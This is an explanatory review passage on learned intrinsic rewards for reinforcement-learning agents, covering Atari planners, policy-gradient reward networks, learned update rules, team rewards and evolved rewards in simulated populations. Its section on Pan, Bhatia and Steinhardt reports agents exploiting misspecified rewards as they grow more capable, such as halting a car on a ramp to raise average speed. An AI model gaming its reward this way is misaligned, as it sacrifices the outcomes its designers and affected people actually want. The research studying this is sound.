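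Training lasted for 5,000 episodes or one million steps, whichever came first. Guo and colleagues then froze the network and tested it in 20 more episodes. The learned bonus significantly improved UCT in 18 of the 25 games. In four of them it raised the average score more than tenfold.

### Would more planning have done as well?

Running the network for the bonus increased the time per decision from about 200 milliseconds to about 300. Guo and colleagues therefore tested two planners that had no bonus and used the extra time for more simulation. One simulated runs of 200 frames instead of 100, and the other simulated 200 runs instead of 100. Both took slightly longer per decision than the planner with the bonus.

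| Average score | Score only | With learned bonus | Score only, longer runs | Score only, more runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StarGunner | 21,050 | 826,785 | 33,000 | 22,755 |
| Q*Bert | 2,706 | 47,599 | 6,444 | 4,456 |
| Breakout | 48 | 746 | 516 | 79 |
| Ms. Pacman | 4,928 | 10,312 | 6,259 | 4,967 |
| Asterix | 11,700 | 60,353 | 99,728 | 77,211 |
| Space Invaders | 1,488 | 1,824 | 2,154 | 1,516 |

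The planner with the bonus outscored the better of these two planners in 15 games and scored lower in ten. In some games, the extra planning accounts for much of the apparent gain. In Breakout, for example, the bonus multiplied the original score by more than 15, but longer runs alone multiplied it by nearly 11. In the median game, the planner with the bonus scored 1.66 times as much as the original planner and 1.26 times as much as the better of the two planners with extra time.

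In StarGunner and Q*Bert, by contrast, no comparable amount of planning came close. Q*Bert's character hops around a pyramid and can fall off. The score doesn't change during the many steps of the fall, so a planner that uses only the score has no early sign of the danger. The network learned to give a negative bonus to a move off the edge. In Ms. Pacman it learned to discourage moves towards a nearby enemy. A planner could have detected both dangers with enough long runs, but the bonus lets it detect them immediately.

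This comparison counts the computation needed to use the learned reward but not the computation needed to find it. At 300 milliseconds per decision, a million training steps would take about 83 hours for each game, while the planners without a bonus need no training. The comparison is therefore not a test of strong mitigation as Bratman and colleagues define it. That much training may be reasonable if the agent will play thousands of games afterwards.

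Even then, the designer could spend the 83 hours training something other than a reward. In 2014, Guo and several of the same colleagues had used UCT to generate training examples for a network that chose the actions itself. The 2016 experiments include no such network trained for the same length of time, so they don't show whether a reward bonus was the best use of those hours.

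## Rewards learned by gradient for deep networks, from 2018

The network that Guo and colleagues trained on Atari games supplied its reward bonus to a planner. Many deep reinforcement-learning agents don't plan. Their policy is a neural network that turns the latest screens into a probability for each action, and they learn by adjusting its weights. A new reward affects such an agent's behaviour only by changing the weight updates made after an episode.

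In *On Learning Intrinsic Rewards for Policy Gradient Methods*, Zheng, Oh and Singh (2018) calculated this delayed effect and used it to improve the reward while the agent was still learning. Their method works backwards through a single policy update, whereas a similar 2010 method by Dabney and Barto, for a learner with a table of values, had to work backwards through the agent's whole lifetime.

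### One update for the policy, one for the reward

A policy-gradient learner makes an action more likely in proportion to the return that followed it. Let θ stand for the weights of the policy network, and let Gᴼ and Gᴸ be the discounted sums of objective reward and learned reward after the agent took action a in state s. The policy update is

θ′ = θ + α (Gᴼ + λGᴸ) ∇ log π(a | s; θ).

Here α is a learning rate, λ is the weight on the learned reward, and moving the policy weights in the direction ∇ log π makes the action more likely.

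The learned reward comes from a second network with weights η. After each policy update, the method moves η so as to raise Jᴼ, the expected objective return of the new policy:

η′ = η + β (∂Jᴼ/∂θ′)(∂θ′/∂η), with ∂θ′/∂η = αλ (∂Gᴸ/∂η) ∇ log π(a | s; θ).

β is another learning rate. The last factor in the first equation is the effect of the reward on the updated policy, and ∂Jᴼ/∂θ′ is the effect of the updated policy on the objective return. Estimating ∂Jᴼ/∂θ′ would normally require a fresh episode with the new policy. To save experience, Zheng and colleagues reuse the old episode and multiply by the ratio of each action's new probability to its old one.

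Suppose an agent in the corridor from the opening example chooses "go" or "take" in S with equal probability, and walks straight to the end after leaving S. Its policy has one weight, which raises the probability of "go", and the learned reward has one adjustable number for each action. For small learning rates, an episode in which the agent goes raises the number for "go" by 9.801 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 2.45, in units of αβλ. An episode in which it takes the reward of 1 raises the number for "take" by only 0.25. If the method first subtracts the average return, about 5.4, the number for "go" rises by 1.1 and the number for "take" falls by 1.1. The experiments use a value network for this kind of comparison.

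For small steps, the method favours rewards that move the policy in the same direction as the objective reward would. If the two directions always agreed exactly, the learned reward would only change the length of the step. It can still help because a single episode gives a noisy estimate of the right direction, especially when objective reward comes late. The reward network combines evidence from many episodes and can reward the agent at the step that led to the later points. This mainly helps when the agent has too little experience. But the calculation ignores the reward's effects on the policy after the next update.

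### Atari games and delayed rewards

Zheng and colleagues added a learned reward to A2C, a standard policy-gradient method, and trained agents with and without it for 50 million steps on each of 15 Atari games. The learned reward raised the score in all 15 games, and in nine by more than 10 per cent on a scale based on human scores. They also tested A2C with a constant bonus of 0.01 for each step the agent survived. The learned reward did better than this bonus in every game except Space Invaders and Asterix. The learned rewards for most actions varied a lot during play, so the network had learned more than a fixed preference for certain actions.

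The comparison is biased towards the learned reward, however. For each game, Zheng and colleagues searched over six values of λ and four values of another setting and reported the best result, while plain A2C kept its default settings. Picking the best of many noisy results inflates the reported score, as in the Boxes search. If all 24 combinations were equally good, the inflation here would be nearly two standard errors, which could account for some of the smaller gains.

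The other test avoided this problem by using the same reward settings throughout. It involved five bodies in the physics simulator MuJoCo, including a one-legged hopper and a four-legged "ant". Zheng and colleagues delivered the accumulated objective reward only every 20 steps, so the learning algorithm, PPO, could not easily link it to the movements that had earned it. After a million steps of training, the learned reward had significantly improved performance on four bodies and worsened it on the ant. It also beat a survival bonus on four bodies and tied with it on the fifth, although the researchers had tuned that bonus separately for each body.

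They then trained the policy on the learned reward alone. On three bodies, the policy did about as well as it had with both rewards. It did worse on the hopper and better on the half-cheetah. A survival bonus alone doesn't reward moving forwards, so the reward network must have learned the objective as well.

Wang, Hu and colleagues (2022), in *Automatic Reward Design via Learning Motivation-Consistent Intrinsic Rewards*, explicitly aimed to make the learned and objective rewards push the policy in the same direction. Their learned reward is a weighted sum of events, such as eating an apple, and they choose the weights to produce this agreement. In a small grid where apples bring 1 and poison brings −1 after a delay of ten steps, their method did better than the 2018 method, which was more sensitive to the delay.

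The events explain some of the result, though. In the experimenters' version of the hopper task, the agent receives objective reward only at the end of an episode, but at every step it observes which of 11 bands the original reward fell into. The learned weights therefore mainly have to restore information that the experimenters had removed.

### A reward that covers a whole life

Training a reward network by looking only one update ahead does little to make it reward an agent for exploring unpromising places where it might learn something useful. In *What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?*, Zheng, Oh and colleagues (2020) therefore returned to the original optimal reward problem, in which the agent starts each lifetime afresh and only the reward function carries over. They searched for the reward weights η that maximize the expected objective return over a whole lifetime, which may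 contain thousands of episodes.

The exact gradient would require working back through every policy update in a life. Zheng and colleagues stop after five updates and use another network to forecast the objective return for the rest of the life. The reward network is recurrent, so it has an internal memory, and it receives every state, action and objective reward since the life began. The policy network receives only the current state and is trained only on the learned reward.

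| World | What the agent has to find out | Episodes per life | What the learned reward favoured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty Rooms | Where an invisible goal lies in four rooms | 200 | New places until the agent finds the goal, then the goal |
| Random ABC | What objects A, B and C are worth | 50 | A and C in turn, then the better one |
| Key-Box | What three boxes are worth, all of which need a key | 5,000 | Fetching the key and finding the best box |
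| Non-stationary ABC | Which of A and C is good, when they swap values every 250 episodes | 1,000 | The better object, with less commitment just before a swap |

In Random ABC, object A is worth between −1 and 1, B between −0.5 and 0, and C between 0 and 0.5, and an episode ends when the agent reaches an object. An agent that always goes to C earns 0.25 per episode on average. If it instead tries A and C once each and then always goes to the better one, it earns about 0.40 per episode from then on. Over 50 episodes, this second strategy earns about 19 in total, compared with 12.5 for always going to C, so trying A is worthwhile even though it may give a bad result in that one episode.

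The learned reward produced almost exactly this strategy. In one example, A was worth 0.2 and C was worth 0.1. The reward favoured A in the first episode, C in the second and A again in the third. It discouraged the agent from visiting B throughout, because B had never been worth anything in any life.

In Non-stationary ABC, the learned reward for the agent's preferred object turned negative a few episodes before the objects' values were swapped. This made the policy more random, so the agent adapted faster after the swap. In Empty Rooms, two standard exploration bonuses kept sending the agent elsewhere after it had found the goal. The learned reward stopped encouraging exploration at that point, because every life in training had contained only one goal.

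Nobody had programmed these rewards to produce curiosity or caution, so the experiments support Singh and colleagues' idea that such motives can arise because they raise fitness. The experiments are much better evidence than the Boxes experiment, whose candidate rewards could not depend on what the agent had already tried.

Training the reward network took many more simulated steps than a single life contains. For Random ABC, it took 200,000 updates, each based on 64 parallel lives with five policy updates of four steps. That comes to about 256 million steps, while a single life lasts at most 500. The agents with ordinary exploration bonuses inherited nothing from earlier lives, so their slower learning shows how valuable inherited knowledge is, but not that learning a reward is the way to obtain it with the least computation.

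### Memory in the reward, and a change of learner

The reward network retains information from earlier episodes and the policy network does not, so the objection to the bird's record of recent actions applies here too. When Zheng and colleagues replaced the recurrent reward network with one that received only the current step, performance dropped sharply. The agents' success therefore depended on added memory as well as on a better reward.

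They also tested RL², a method that gives the policy itself a memory and trains it across many lives. RL² did better than the learned reward, although agents with the learned reward eventually came close. Part of RL²'s lead comes from the start of each life, when its agent can already navigate the grid while the other agents move randomly. MAML, which passes on a good starting policy without such a memory, did worse than the learned reward.

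The case for putting knowledge in the reward is stronger when the agent changes. Zheng and colleagues took the reward trained for Random ABC and gave it to three new kinds of agent:

- an agent whose controls worked in reverse, so that "left" moved it right and "up" moved it down;
- an agent that could also move diagonally;
- an agent that learned by Q-learning instead of policy gradient.

All three agents learned successfully, because the reward depends on where the agent ends up, not on which action it took. RL² and MAML did badly with reversed controls. Their policies have no outputs for the diagonal moves and can't be transferred to a different learning algorithm.

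This seems to conflict with the results of Booth and colleagues, who found that changing the learning rate could make a good reward for Hungry-Thirsty work badly. The difference may be due to the task. In Random ABC, the reward identifies the right object in each episode, and most learners can reach an object in a five-by-five room. A Hungry-Thirsty agent has to learn a longer sequence of behaviour, so more depends on how it explores. Testing three changes of agent in one small world is not enough to tell whether this explanation is right.

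### Correcting a designer's hints

Designers often know something about a task that the objective reward doesn't express. They may add a bonus for it, as Randløv and Alstrøm did for their cyclist, and get the bonus wrong. Gupta, Chandak and colleagues (2023), in *Behavior Alignment via Reward Function Optimization*, let the designer supply a hint H and then learn how far to trust it. The agent reward is

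R(s, a) = φ₁ + φ₂ Rᴼ(s, a) + φ₃ H(s, a),

where the three φ's can depend on the situation. Gupta and colleagues choose them, together with the learner's discount factor γ, by solving

maximise Jᴼ(θ∗) − cγ, where θ∗ is the policy that the learner reaches with R and γ.

This is a bilevel problem, with the agent's learning nested inside the search for a reward, as in 2009. The search scores rewards only by objective return, so a misleading hint should lose its influence. The term −cγ favours rewards that let even a short-sighted learner do well, like the potentials that led the one-step planner through the corridor.

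The difficulty is to find how θ∗ depends on the reward without following every update that led to it. Gupta and colleagues use the fact that the learner's average update, u(θ, φ), is zero when learning has finished. If a small change in φ alters u, θ must move just enough to bring it back to zero:

dθ∗/dφ = −(∂u/∂φ) / (∂u/∂θ).

For example, let ∂u/∂φ be 2 and ∂u/∂θ be −4. Raising φ by 0.1 then raises the final θ by 0.05 (0.1 × 2/4). With many weights, the division becomes a matrix inverse, which the method approximates. This calculation covers the effect of φ on the end point of learning, whereas the 2018 and 2020 methods compute its effect only one and five updates ahead, respectively, and then rely on an estimate.

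One test was CartPole, in which the agent balances a pole on a moving cart. It earns 1 for each step the pole stays up, up to a maximum of 500. The good hint added 5 for choosing the same action as a controller known to work and subtracted 1 for choosing the other. The bad hint had the opposite signs.

| Use of the hint | Average score, good hint | Average score, bad hint |
|---|---|---|
| Learned combination | 487.2 | 475.5 |
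| Added to the objective reward | 498.9 | 9.04 |
| Used as a potential for shaping | 8.98 | 500 |

When the designer simply adds the bad hint to the reward, a correct action earns 1 − 5 = −4 and a wrong one earns 2. An agent that keeps the pole up by following the controller loses reward at every step, so it does better to let the pole fall.

The odd results in the last row also follow from the arithmetic. Over the rest of an episode the potentials cancel, as they did in the corridor, leaving minus the hint for the current action. The good hint therefore lowers the return of a correct action by 6 relative to a wrong one, and the bad hint raises it by 6. The perfect score in the last column is accidental, because it comes from subtracting a bad hint. It does not contradict the theorem of Ng and colleagues, which requires a potential that depends only on the state.

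The learned combination was never the best of the three, but it was the only one that worked with both hints. The bad hint was an easier test than it looks, because it was always wrong, so the method could have turned it into a good hint by making φ₃ negative. The mountain-car task was a better test because its hint, which rewarded high speed, was only partly useful. On that task, the learned combination scored 0.90 out of 1, against 0.63 for simple addition.

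Gupta and colleagues also proved that a reward can compensate for flaws in the learning rule. Most policy-gradient methods leave out a factor of γᵗ that the true gradient contains, which gives too much weight to late steps. Some combination of reward and discount factor makes the flawed update equal to the correct one. For instance, the learner could use a discount factor of 0 and receive as its reward each action's long-run value multiplied by a correction for the missing factor. As with the ideal potentials, a designer would have to solve the task before computing such a reward. A similar result covers learners that reuse data from an old policy without correcting for the change in policy.

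These experiments also required a lot of computation. They covered four fairly simple tasks and in total took the equivalent of one processor thread running for 15 to 16 years. Gupta and colleagues mention a similar bilevel method that another group published at about the same time. That group discussed applying it to reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common way of training language models on people's preferences.

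### When the agent becomes more capable

The small examples suggest that a reward fitted to one learner can do harm if the designer later gives that learner a larger network, better sensors or more training. The bonus that helped shallow planners in the corridor left deeper ones with nothing, and the reward tuned for a life of 25,000 steps kept Sorg's agent away from the fish when the agent lived longer.

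In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) studied a related problem in deep networks. They wrote nine imperfect rewards for four tasks: controlling traffic, setting pandemic restrictions, giving insulin and playing the Atari game Riverraid. For each task they also defined a true reward, which corresponds to the objective reward here. They trained agents on the imperfect rewards and varied the agents' capability, mainly by making the network 100 to 10,000 times larger.

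In five of the nine cases, the true reward fell as the agents became more capable. In four of those five, it fell abruptly at a certain level of capability. In one of the traffic tasks, for example, the designer wanted short commutes but rewarded high average speed, and the agent controlled a car that had to merge onto a motorway. Small networks learned to merge, which briefly slowed the other cars, but larger ones stopped the car on the ramp. Traffic on the motorway then flowed freely and the average speed rose, but the people in the stopped car never arrived.

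Other kinds of capability had similar effects. In Riverraid, the true reward rose at first with training, then fell as the agent kept optimising an imperfect reward. In the traffic task, finer control of acceleration lowered the true reward while the imperfect reward stayed roughly the same.

Pan and colleagues chose their rewards as plausible mistakes and did not tune them to the weaker agents, so their count of five in nine does not estimate how often an optimal reward would fail. But a search could easily select a reward of this kind. If a designer ran the search with small networks, a reward for average speed would pass every test, because small networks merge properly. Some of the imperfect rewards were harmless. One for Riverraid favored surviving while shooting as little as possible, and larger networks both survived longer and scored more points by the true reward.

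The danger depends on whether the reward stays fixed. With the 2018 method, the reward network continues to learn from the objective reward, so if a stronger policy starts to sacrifice that reward, the next updates of η should counteract this. The correction may come too late if the behaviour changes abruptly. The 2020 reward networks have fixed weights after training. The agent with diagonal moves still learned well from them, although it was slightly more capable than the agents used in their training, but Zheng and colleagues didn't test policies with much larger networks.

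*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) cites several works that discuss restricting an agent's optimisation power to reduce the risks of a misspecified objective. A reward tuned to a bounded agent gives designers a practical reason for such caution, because they have no evidence that it works outside the limits for which it was tuned.

### Learning the update rule instead

A designer can also improve a weak learner instead of changing its reward. In *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2020), Oh, Hessel and colleagues used data from many environments to learn the rule for updating an agent's weights. Their method discovered both what the agent should predict, in place of the usual value function, and how to learn from those predictions. Two of the researchers, Junhyuk Oh and Satinder Singh, had also worked on the learned rewards of 2018 and 2020.

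Oh, Farquhar and colleagues published a more powerful version in *Nature* in 2025. According to *[Paper Notes] Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (2026), a reader's summary of that paper, the learned rule Disco57 scored 13.86 on a benchmark of Atari games and outperformed human-designed rules. The score is an average over the middle half of the results, and researchers usually scale such scores so that a human player gets 1. Disco57 also worked on ProcGen, Crafter and NetHack, three benchmarks that were not used to discover it. Another rule, Disco103, was discovered using a more varied set of environments and did better still.

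Google DeepMind's *disco rl*, the project page for the paper, reports that the predictions differ in meaning from those in existing algorithms. They identify upcoming events, such as a large reward or a change in how random the agent's policy is.

In the policy update from 2018, a learned reward can change only the factor Gᴼ + λGᴸ, while a learned rule can replace the whole expression. If the set of possible rules includes every update that a learned reward could produce, the best rule is at least as good as the best reward, for the same reason that an optimal reward is never worse than the objective reward. However, a larger set is harder to search, so the rule that a designer finds may be worse.

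A learned rule also keeps the designer's reward as the agent's objective, so a more capable agent isn't given a second goal to pursue at the first one's expense, though the rule may still have its own biases. A learned reward is easier to move between agents because any algorithm that accepts a reward can use it, while a learned rule needs an agent that makes the predictions it requires.

Experiments comparing learned rewards with learned algorithms, under the same training budget, would be more informative than these general considerations. Even within the study of learned algorithms, Goldie, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?*, criticised a severe lack of comparisons between methods. For now, designers have the clearest reason to learn a reward when they have one fixed learning algorithm and many related tasks. If they can replace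 the algorithm, learning a new one is a strong alternative.

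## Rewards for groups and evolving populations

An agent in a group has an additional limit, because the results of its actions depend partly on other members whose behavior it can't predict with certainty. It is also less obvious whose success its reward should serve. Most researchers have scored either the whole group or each member, but a few, including Ackley and Littman in 1991, have let simulated populations live and die without any score.

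### Teammates with different rewards

In 2012, Liu, Singh and colleagues extended the optimal reward problem to teams, in *Optimal Rewards in Multiagent Teams*. The members of a team share one objective reward and can't communicate, but each may have its own agent reward. In simplified notation, the problem is to find

(R₁∗, …, Rₙ∗) = arg max 𝔼[Uᴼ(h)], with h ∼ ⟨A₁(R₁), …, Aₙ(Rₙ), M⟩.

Here Aᵢ(Rᵢ) is the i-th agent with its own reward Rᵢ, M is the environment, h is the team's joint history, and Uᴼ is the average objective reward per step.

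Agents that have the same goal can sometimes do better with different rewards. Suppose a team earns 1 if one agent gathers food while the other repairs a shelter, and nothing otherwise. Each agent expects its partner to choose each job with probability 0.5. Both jobs then look equally good, so the agents choose at random and the team earns 0.5 on average. If both agents get a bonus of 0.1 for gathering food, they both gather food and the team earns nothing. If one gets the bonus for food and the other gets it for repairs, the team earns 1 every time.

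More computation wouldn't break the original tie, because neither agent knows what the other will do. The agents could learn each other's habits, but that can mislead them. If both gathered food the first time, each would expect its partner to gather food again, and both would switch to repairs. They would eventually settle into separate jobs by chance, whereas giving them different rewards would separate them from the start.

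Liu and colleagues tested two-agent teams with the nested design of Bratman and colleagues, using UCT as the planner and PGRD as the critic. The planner had a correct model of the grid but had to predict its partner's actions from their past frequencies.

The convergence proof for PGRD requires a fixed model. Here each agent's model of its partner keeps changing as the partner's reward changes, so the proof doesn't apply, and it was unclear whether the two critics would converge.

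One task, Food-Shelter, had two natural roles. Food appeared at the end of one of five corridors, and the shelter had a 0.3 probability of breaking at each step and stayed broken until an agent repaired it. An agent that left for ten steps had about a 3 per cent chance of finding the shelter intact, so one agent had to stay close. In the other task, Pursuit, the two agents had to pin a moving prey in a corner, and neither agent had an obvious role.

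Liu and colleagues compared a team that used the objective reward for both agents, a team that learned a separate reward for each agent, and a team that learned a single reward for both. The team with separate rewards outperformed the team with the objective reward in both tasks, even after Liu and colleagues counted the computation spent on learning the rewards, so the result meets the standard of strong mitigation. Learning was stable, and separate rewards could lead to better specialisation than any shared reward, learned or given. In the journal version, *Optimal Rewards for Cooperative Agents* (2014), Liu, Singh and colleagues also set out to test whether the advantage held when an agent had a poor model of its partner.

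These comparisons are unusually well matched because they use the same planners and equal computing time. The team with a single learned reward also helps to separate the benefit of a better reward from the benefit of giving agents different rewards. Food-Shelter is a weak argument for learning rewards, however, because a designer could assign its two roles by hand. Pursuit is therefore the more useful test, though results from two agents in a small grid are weak evidence about larger teams.

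### Internal rewards in Capture the Flag

In *Human-level performance in 3D multiplayer games with population-based reinforcement learning* (2019), Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues used selection instead of a gradient to find rewards. Their agents played Capture the Flag, a video game in which each team tries to steal the other's flag and carry it home. The objective was to win, but an agent received the result only at the end of a game, and that result also depended on its teammate and opponents.

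Each of the 30 agents in the population had its own internal rewards, a set of weights on events such as picking up a flag or tagging an opponent. Each agent learned from these rewards while an outer process tracked how often it won. An agent that fell too far behind a better one received a copy of the better agent's network and rewards, with random changes to the rewards and to settings such as the learning rate.

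This is a nested search like the one from 2009, but it doesn't start a fresh learner for every candidate reward, so the whole search fits into one training run of about 450,000 games per agent. But a reward gets credit for skills that the agent using it learned under earlier rewards. The final weights therefore suit experienced players, and a beginner might not learn well from them.

Agents rewarded only for winning learned nothing, which is strong evidence that a learner with such rare feedback needs some other reward. A person could supply a workable one, since agents with hand-tuned rewards for game events did learn. But those agents levelled off below strong human players, whom the evolved agents surpassed. The gap between the hand-tuned and evolved agents doesn't cleanly measure how much evolving the rewards helped, because the evolved agents also had evolving learning settings and a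 network that worked on two time scales.

### Whose success counts?

Teammates in Capture the Flag win or lose together, but in a social dilemma each member does better by leaving the work to others, although everyone does badly if nobody works. Jane Wang, Edward Hughes and colleagues studied two such games in their 2019 paper *Evolving Intrinsic Motivations for Altruistic Behavior*. In Cleanup, five agents collect apples that grow only while someone cleans a river, and cleaning earns no apples. In Harvest, apples grow back only near other apples, so picking too many stops them from growing back.

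Each agent received a reward for its own apples plus the output of a small evolved network. The network took every player's recent earnings as input, so evolution could make other agents' success raise or lower an agent's reward.

The unit of selection matters when an action hurts the agent but helps its group. Suppose an agent loses 2 apples by cleaning, but its cleaning produces 1 apple for each of the five players, including itself. The agent ends up 1 apple worse off than if it had not cleaned, while the group gains 3 in total.

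- If chance forms the groups and selection compares individuals, both kinds of agent meet the same number of cleaners on average. Agents that clean earn 1 apple less, so a reward that encourages cleaning dies out.
- If cleaners play only with other cleaners, each earns 5 − 2 = 3 apples, while agents that never clean earn none. A reward for cleaning now spreads even though selection still compares individuals.
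- If all five players share one reward function and selection compares the total earnings of groups, a reward for cleaning wins as well.

The simulations followed this pattern. In random groups, agents with separately evolved reward networks did no better in Cleanup than agents without such networks, and only moderately better in Harvest. Agents did well when cooperative agents played together. They also did well in random groups when all the players shared one reward network, which was selected by the group's earnings, although their policies still competed individually.

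The result shows that the choice of fitness function F in the optimal reward problem matters. With the same agents and the same candidate rewards, the optimal reward differs depending on whether F counts one agent's apples or everyone's.

It is less clear that the evolved rewards made up for a limit on computation or memory. Even a perfect planner may not clean if its reward counts only its own apples. The agents without a reward network had an objective reward that suited individuals but not the group. To test whether the evolved reward made up for a limit, the experimenters would need to compare it with a reward that gives every agent the group's total, since that total is what the group's designer cares about.

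### A population without a judge

Kanagawa and Doya (2024), in *Evolution of Rewards for Food and Motor Action*, used no external evaluator. Their agents are discs that push themselves around a flat world and eat food by touching it. Each piece of food adds 1 unit of energy. Staying alive uses 0.001 units per step, and movement uses additional energy in proportion to its force. One piece of food lasts 1,000 steps for a resting agent but only about 300 for an agent moving at full force.

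At every step, each agent dies with a probability that rises with age and falls with energy. It has a child with a probability that rises with energy. The child takes 40 per cent of its parent's energy and inherits the parent's two reward weights with random mutations. Its reward is

r = w_food × food eaten + 0.01 × w_move × force of movement.

These rewards spread when the agents that carry them live long enough and eat well enough to reproduce, without anyone scoring the rewards. Each agent is born with random weights in its policy network, so it has to learn its behaviour from scratch. Ackley and Littman's comparison did not include a population that inherited rewards but not policies.

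Kanagawa and Doya ran the baseline world five times for about ten million steps, or 300 to 400 generations, with both weights starting near zero. They then changed the size of the world or the location of the food.

| World | Average lifetime in steps | Evolved weight for food | Evolved weight for movement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 6,310 | positive, mostly above 4 | strongly positive in two runs, slightly negative in three |
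| Larger, so food is sparser | 5,718 | positive | positive or negative, slightly lower than in the baseline |
| Smaller, so food is denser | 120,668 | slightly positive | no clear trend |
| Food around the centre | 74,318 | little change | little change |
| Food patch that moves between corners | 6,794 | positive | mostly negative |

The liking for food is the clearest result. All five baseline runs ended with a positive weight on food. Without selection, mutations would be equally likely to raise or lower the weight, so this would have a 1 in 32 chance of happening. The same outcome in the larger world makes chance an even less likely explanation.

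The weights for movement are harder to interpret because chance could easily produce a split of two runs to three. The difference in size is more informative. No baseline run ended with a strongly negative weight, probably because agents heavily penalized for moving don't reach food.

Kanagawa and Doya were surprised that a strong reward for movement could persist, because movement wastes energy. They suggest that it gets newborns to explore before they have found any food, though it may hinder agents that can already forage. The published formula implies that this reward can easily dominate the total. With a movement weight of 1, an agent running at full force earns about 1.1 per step, so four steps earn more than a meal does at a food weight of 4. Such agents may have eaten largely because they kept bumping into food.

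Kanagawa and Doya attribute the small changes in the two easy worlds to weak selection, since almost any agent there can find food. That is plausible, but the weights may also have stayed near zero partly because agents there lived longer, leaving too few generations for larger changes. Weights change only at birth, and ten million steps contain about 1,600 average lifetimes in the baseline but only about 85 in the smaller world. Comparing the worlds after equal numbers of births would separate these explanations.

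Selection controlled the most important reward but left others poorly controlled, and some evolved rewards encouraged harmful behavior. When Kanagawa and Doya added poisonous food, which takes energy away, most runs evolved a positive reward weight for eating it. The weight for ordinary food was larger, and the world could hold up to 120 ordinary items and 40 poisonous ones. An agent that ate them in that proportion and lost 0.6 units of energy to each poisonous item would still gain 2.4 units from every four items. For nutrient-poor food, which gave 0.2 units, the evolved weights ranged from negative to positive.

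This study is better evidence about where rewards come from than about how well they serve a limited agent. Kanagawa and Doya compared the evolved weights with a random walk, which shows that selection acted on the weights but not how much they prolonged life. Evolution could have selected weights of 1 for food and −0.002 for movement, which reward exactly the change in energy, apart from the constant amount used to stay alive. A control population with these weights fixed would have shown whether the evolved weights were any better. Kanagawa and Doya never varied the size of the agents' networks, and they raised the energy used by living and moving only to find settings under which populations survived.

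### Rewards that change with a mother's experience

Random mutation needs many generations to adjust a reward. In *Continuously evolving rewards in an open-ended environment*, Bailey (2025) proposed a faster method, RULE, in which a mother's experience changes the rewards she passes on. Bailey ran it in a simulated ecosystem whose inhabitants, "Ents", eat plants, mate and live for at most 200 seconds.

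An Ent's reward has seven components, including food, offspring, pain and the collection of coins. For each component except pain, it inherits a coefficient and an expectation of how much reward it should have accumulated by each age. When it gives birth, it compares its actual total with this expectation:

- if it has received more than expected, it passes on a slightly higher coefficient and a higher expectation;
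- if it has received less, it passes on lower values of both.

All the Ents share one policy network, which keeps learning from all their experience. An Ent doesn't observe its inherited coefficients, so a change in them can't directly give that Ent its own behaviour. Instead, it changes the rewards that train the shared policy. Bailey compares the process to a majority vote.

To test RULE, Bailey gave coins a coefficient of 0.3, the same as food, though they were useless and took time to collect. Populations survived a constant supply of up to 30 coins every ten seconds, but at 50 or more they always starved or failed to reproduce. In the main experiment, the supply started at 10 and kept rising over 20,000 seconds to far beyond the fatal level.

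| What could change during the run | Populations surviving, slower increase | Populations surviving, faster increase |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Bodies, through genes | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Policy | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Policy and bodies | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Policy and rewards | 8 of 10 | 10 of 12 |
| Policy, rewards and bodies | 9 of 12 | 0 of 12 |

In the surviving populations, the coefficient for coins fell to about 0.03 or 0.04. Ents that spent their time on coins had fewer children, so mothers that collected less had more influence on the next generation. This outweighed an opposite effect, in which many mothers collected more coins than expected as coins became common and passed on a greater liking for them. The method depends on natural selection to correct its tendency to reinforce whatever is plentiful.

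When the coin supply rose slowly, Ents whose bodies could evolve became smaller and shorter-lived, and some populations grew large enough to collect nearly all the coins without collapsing. When the supply rose quickly, every population with evolving bodies died out. Bailey suggests that harmful genetic variation reduced their numbers before the rewards had time to adjust.

Bailey then made the collected items useful or harmful. When they supplied energy and aided reproduction, their coefficient rose to the maximum of 1 and the coefficient for food fell. This also happened when the Ents had no previous experience of such items and started with a coefficient of 0.001. From the same starting point, the coefficient for useless coins stayed near zero. When the items were harmful, nine of 12 populations survived a weak poison that became common slowly, but none of 12 survived a strong one that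 became common quickly. Bailey attributes the difference to how quickly the poison became common, but its strength also differed, so either or both could explain the difference.

The controls show that learning alone did not rescue a population from a bad reward, but they don't show that RULE beats a good fixed reward, because every control population kept the misguided reward for coins. A population with that coefficient fixed at zero would probably have ignored the coins from the start. Bailey argues that a reward only for surviving offspring would come too rarely to teach the necessary behaviour, but didn't test such a reward. Bailey also didn't compare RULE with random mutation of the coefficients, which would have shown how much the mothers' experience contributed.

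The learners' limits may still be part of the explanation. Bailey suggests that a policy of collecting fewer coins could have earned more even under the original reward, because early death carried a penalty of 1 and ended the Ent's chance to reproduce. The Ents might have found this policy with many restarts, but their population died out first. If so, changing the reward made up for too little time to learn. This is uncertain because four coins were enough to offset the penalty for an early death, and an individual's reward did not depend on whether the population survived. Bailey varied the environment rather than the network's size or the length of training, so the experiments don't show whether the learners' limits contributed.

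### Does evolution explain the agent too?

In the last two studies, survival replaces the designer's fitness function. Hamidi and Deacon (2025), in *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*, argue that this is a real difference, not just another way to write an objective. An optimiser uses a measure of quality to decide which direction to move, whereas evolution produces variants without such guidance and keeps those that live long enough to reproduce. This single requirement can lead to wings, eyes and ears without a separate target for each.

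They use this to explain where reward comes from. Like Singh and colleagues, they trace an animal's rewards to evolution over many generations. But they add that a similar process might operate within a single brain, if patterns of neural activity can copy themselves with variations and compete. Some of those patterns might represent reward functions, so an individual could evolve new rewards during its life. They acknowledge that such mechanisms are hypothetical.

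RULE combines elements of Darwin's and Lamarck's views of evolution. Hamidi and Deacon contrast Darwin's undirected variation with Lamarck's view, which they liken to learning by gradient because an objective drives the changes. In RULE, an Ent mother changes her child's coefficients in a direction set by her own experience, and selection then acts on the results.

Hamidi and Deacon also hold that evolution alone can't define what an agent is. They turn to homeostasis, the regulation that keeps a living thing's energy, temperature and other conditions within bounds, and then to the physics of how living things first came to sustain and copy themselves. They think a theory of agency has to start from that physics, and they expect it to have practical consequences, particularly for learners with limited resources.

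The simulations illustrate why selection might not be enough. Kanagawa and Doya let evolution set two reward weights, but before selection could begin, they had to decide what counted as an individual, what it needed to stay alive, when it could reproduce and which two quantities could be rewarding.

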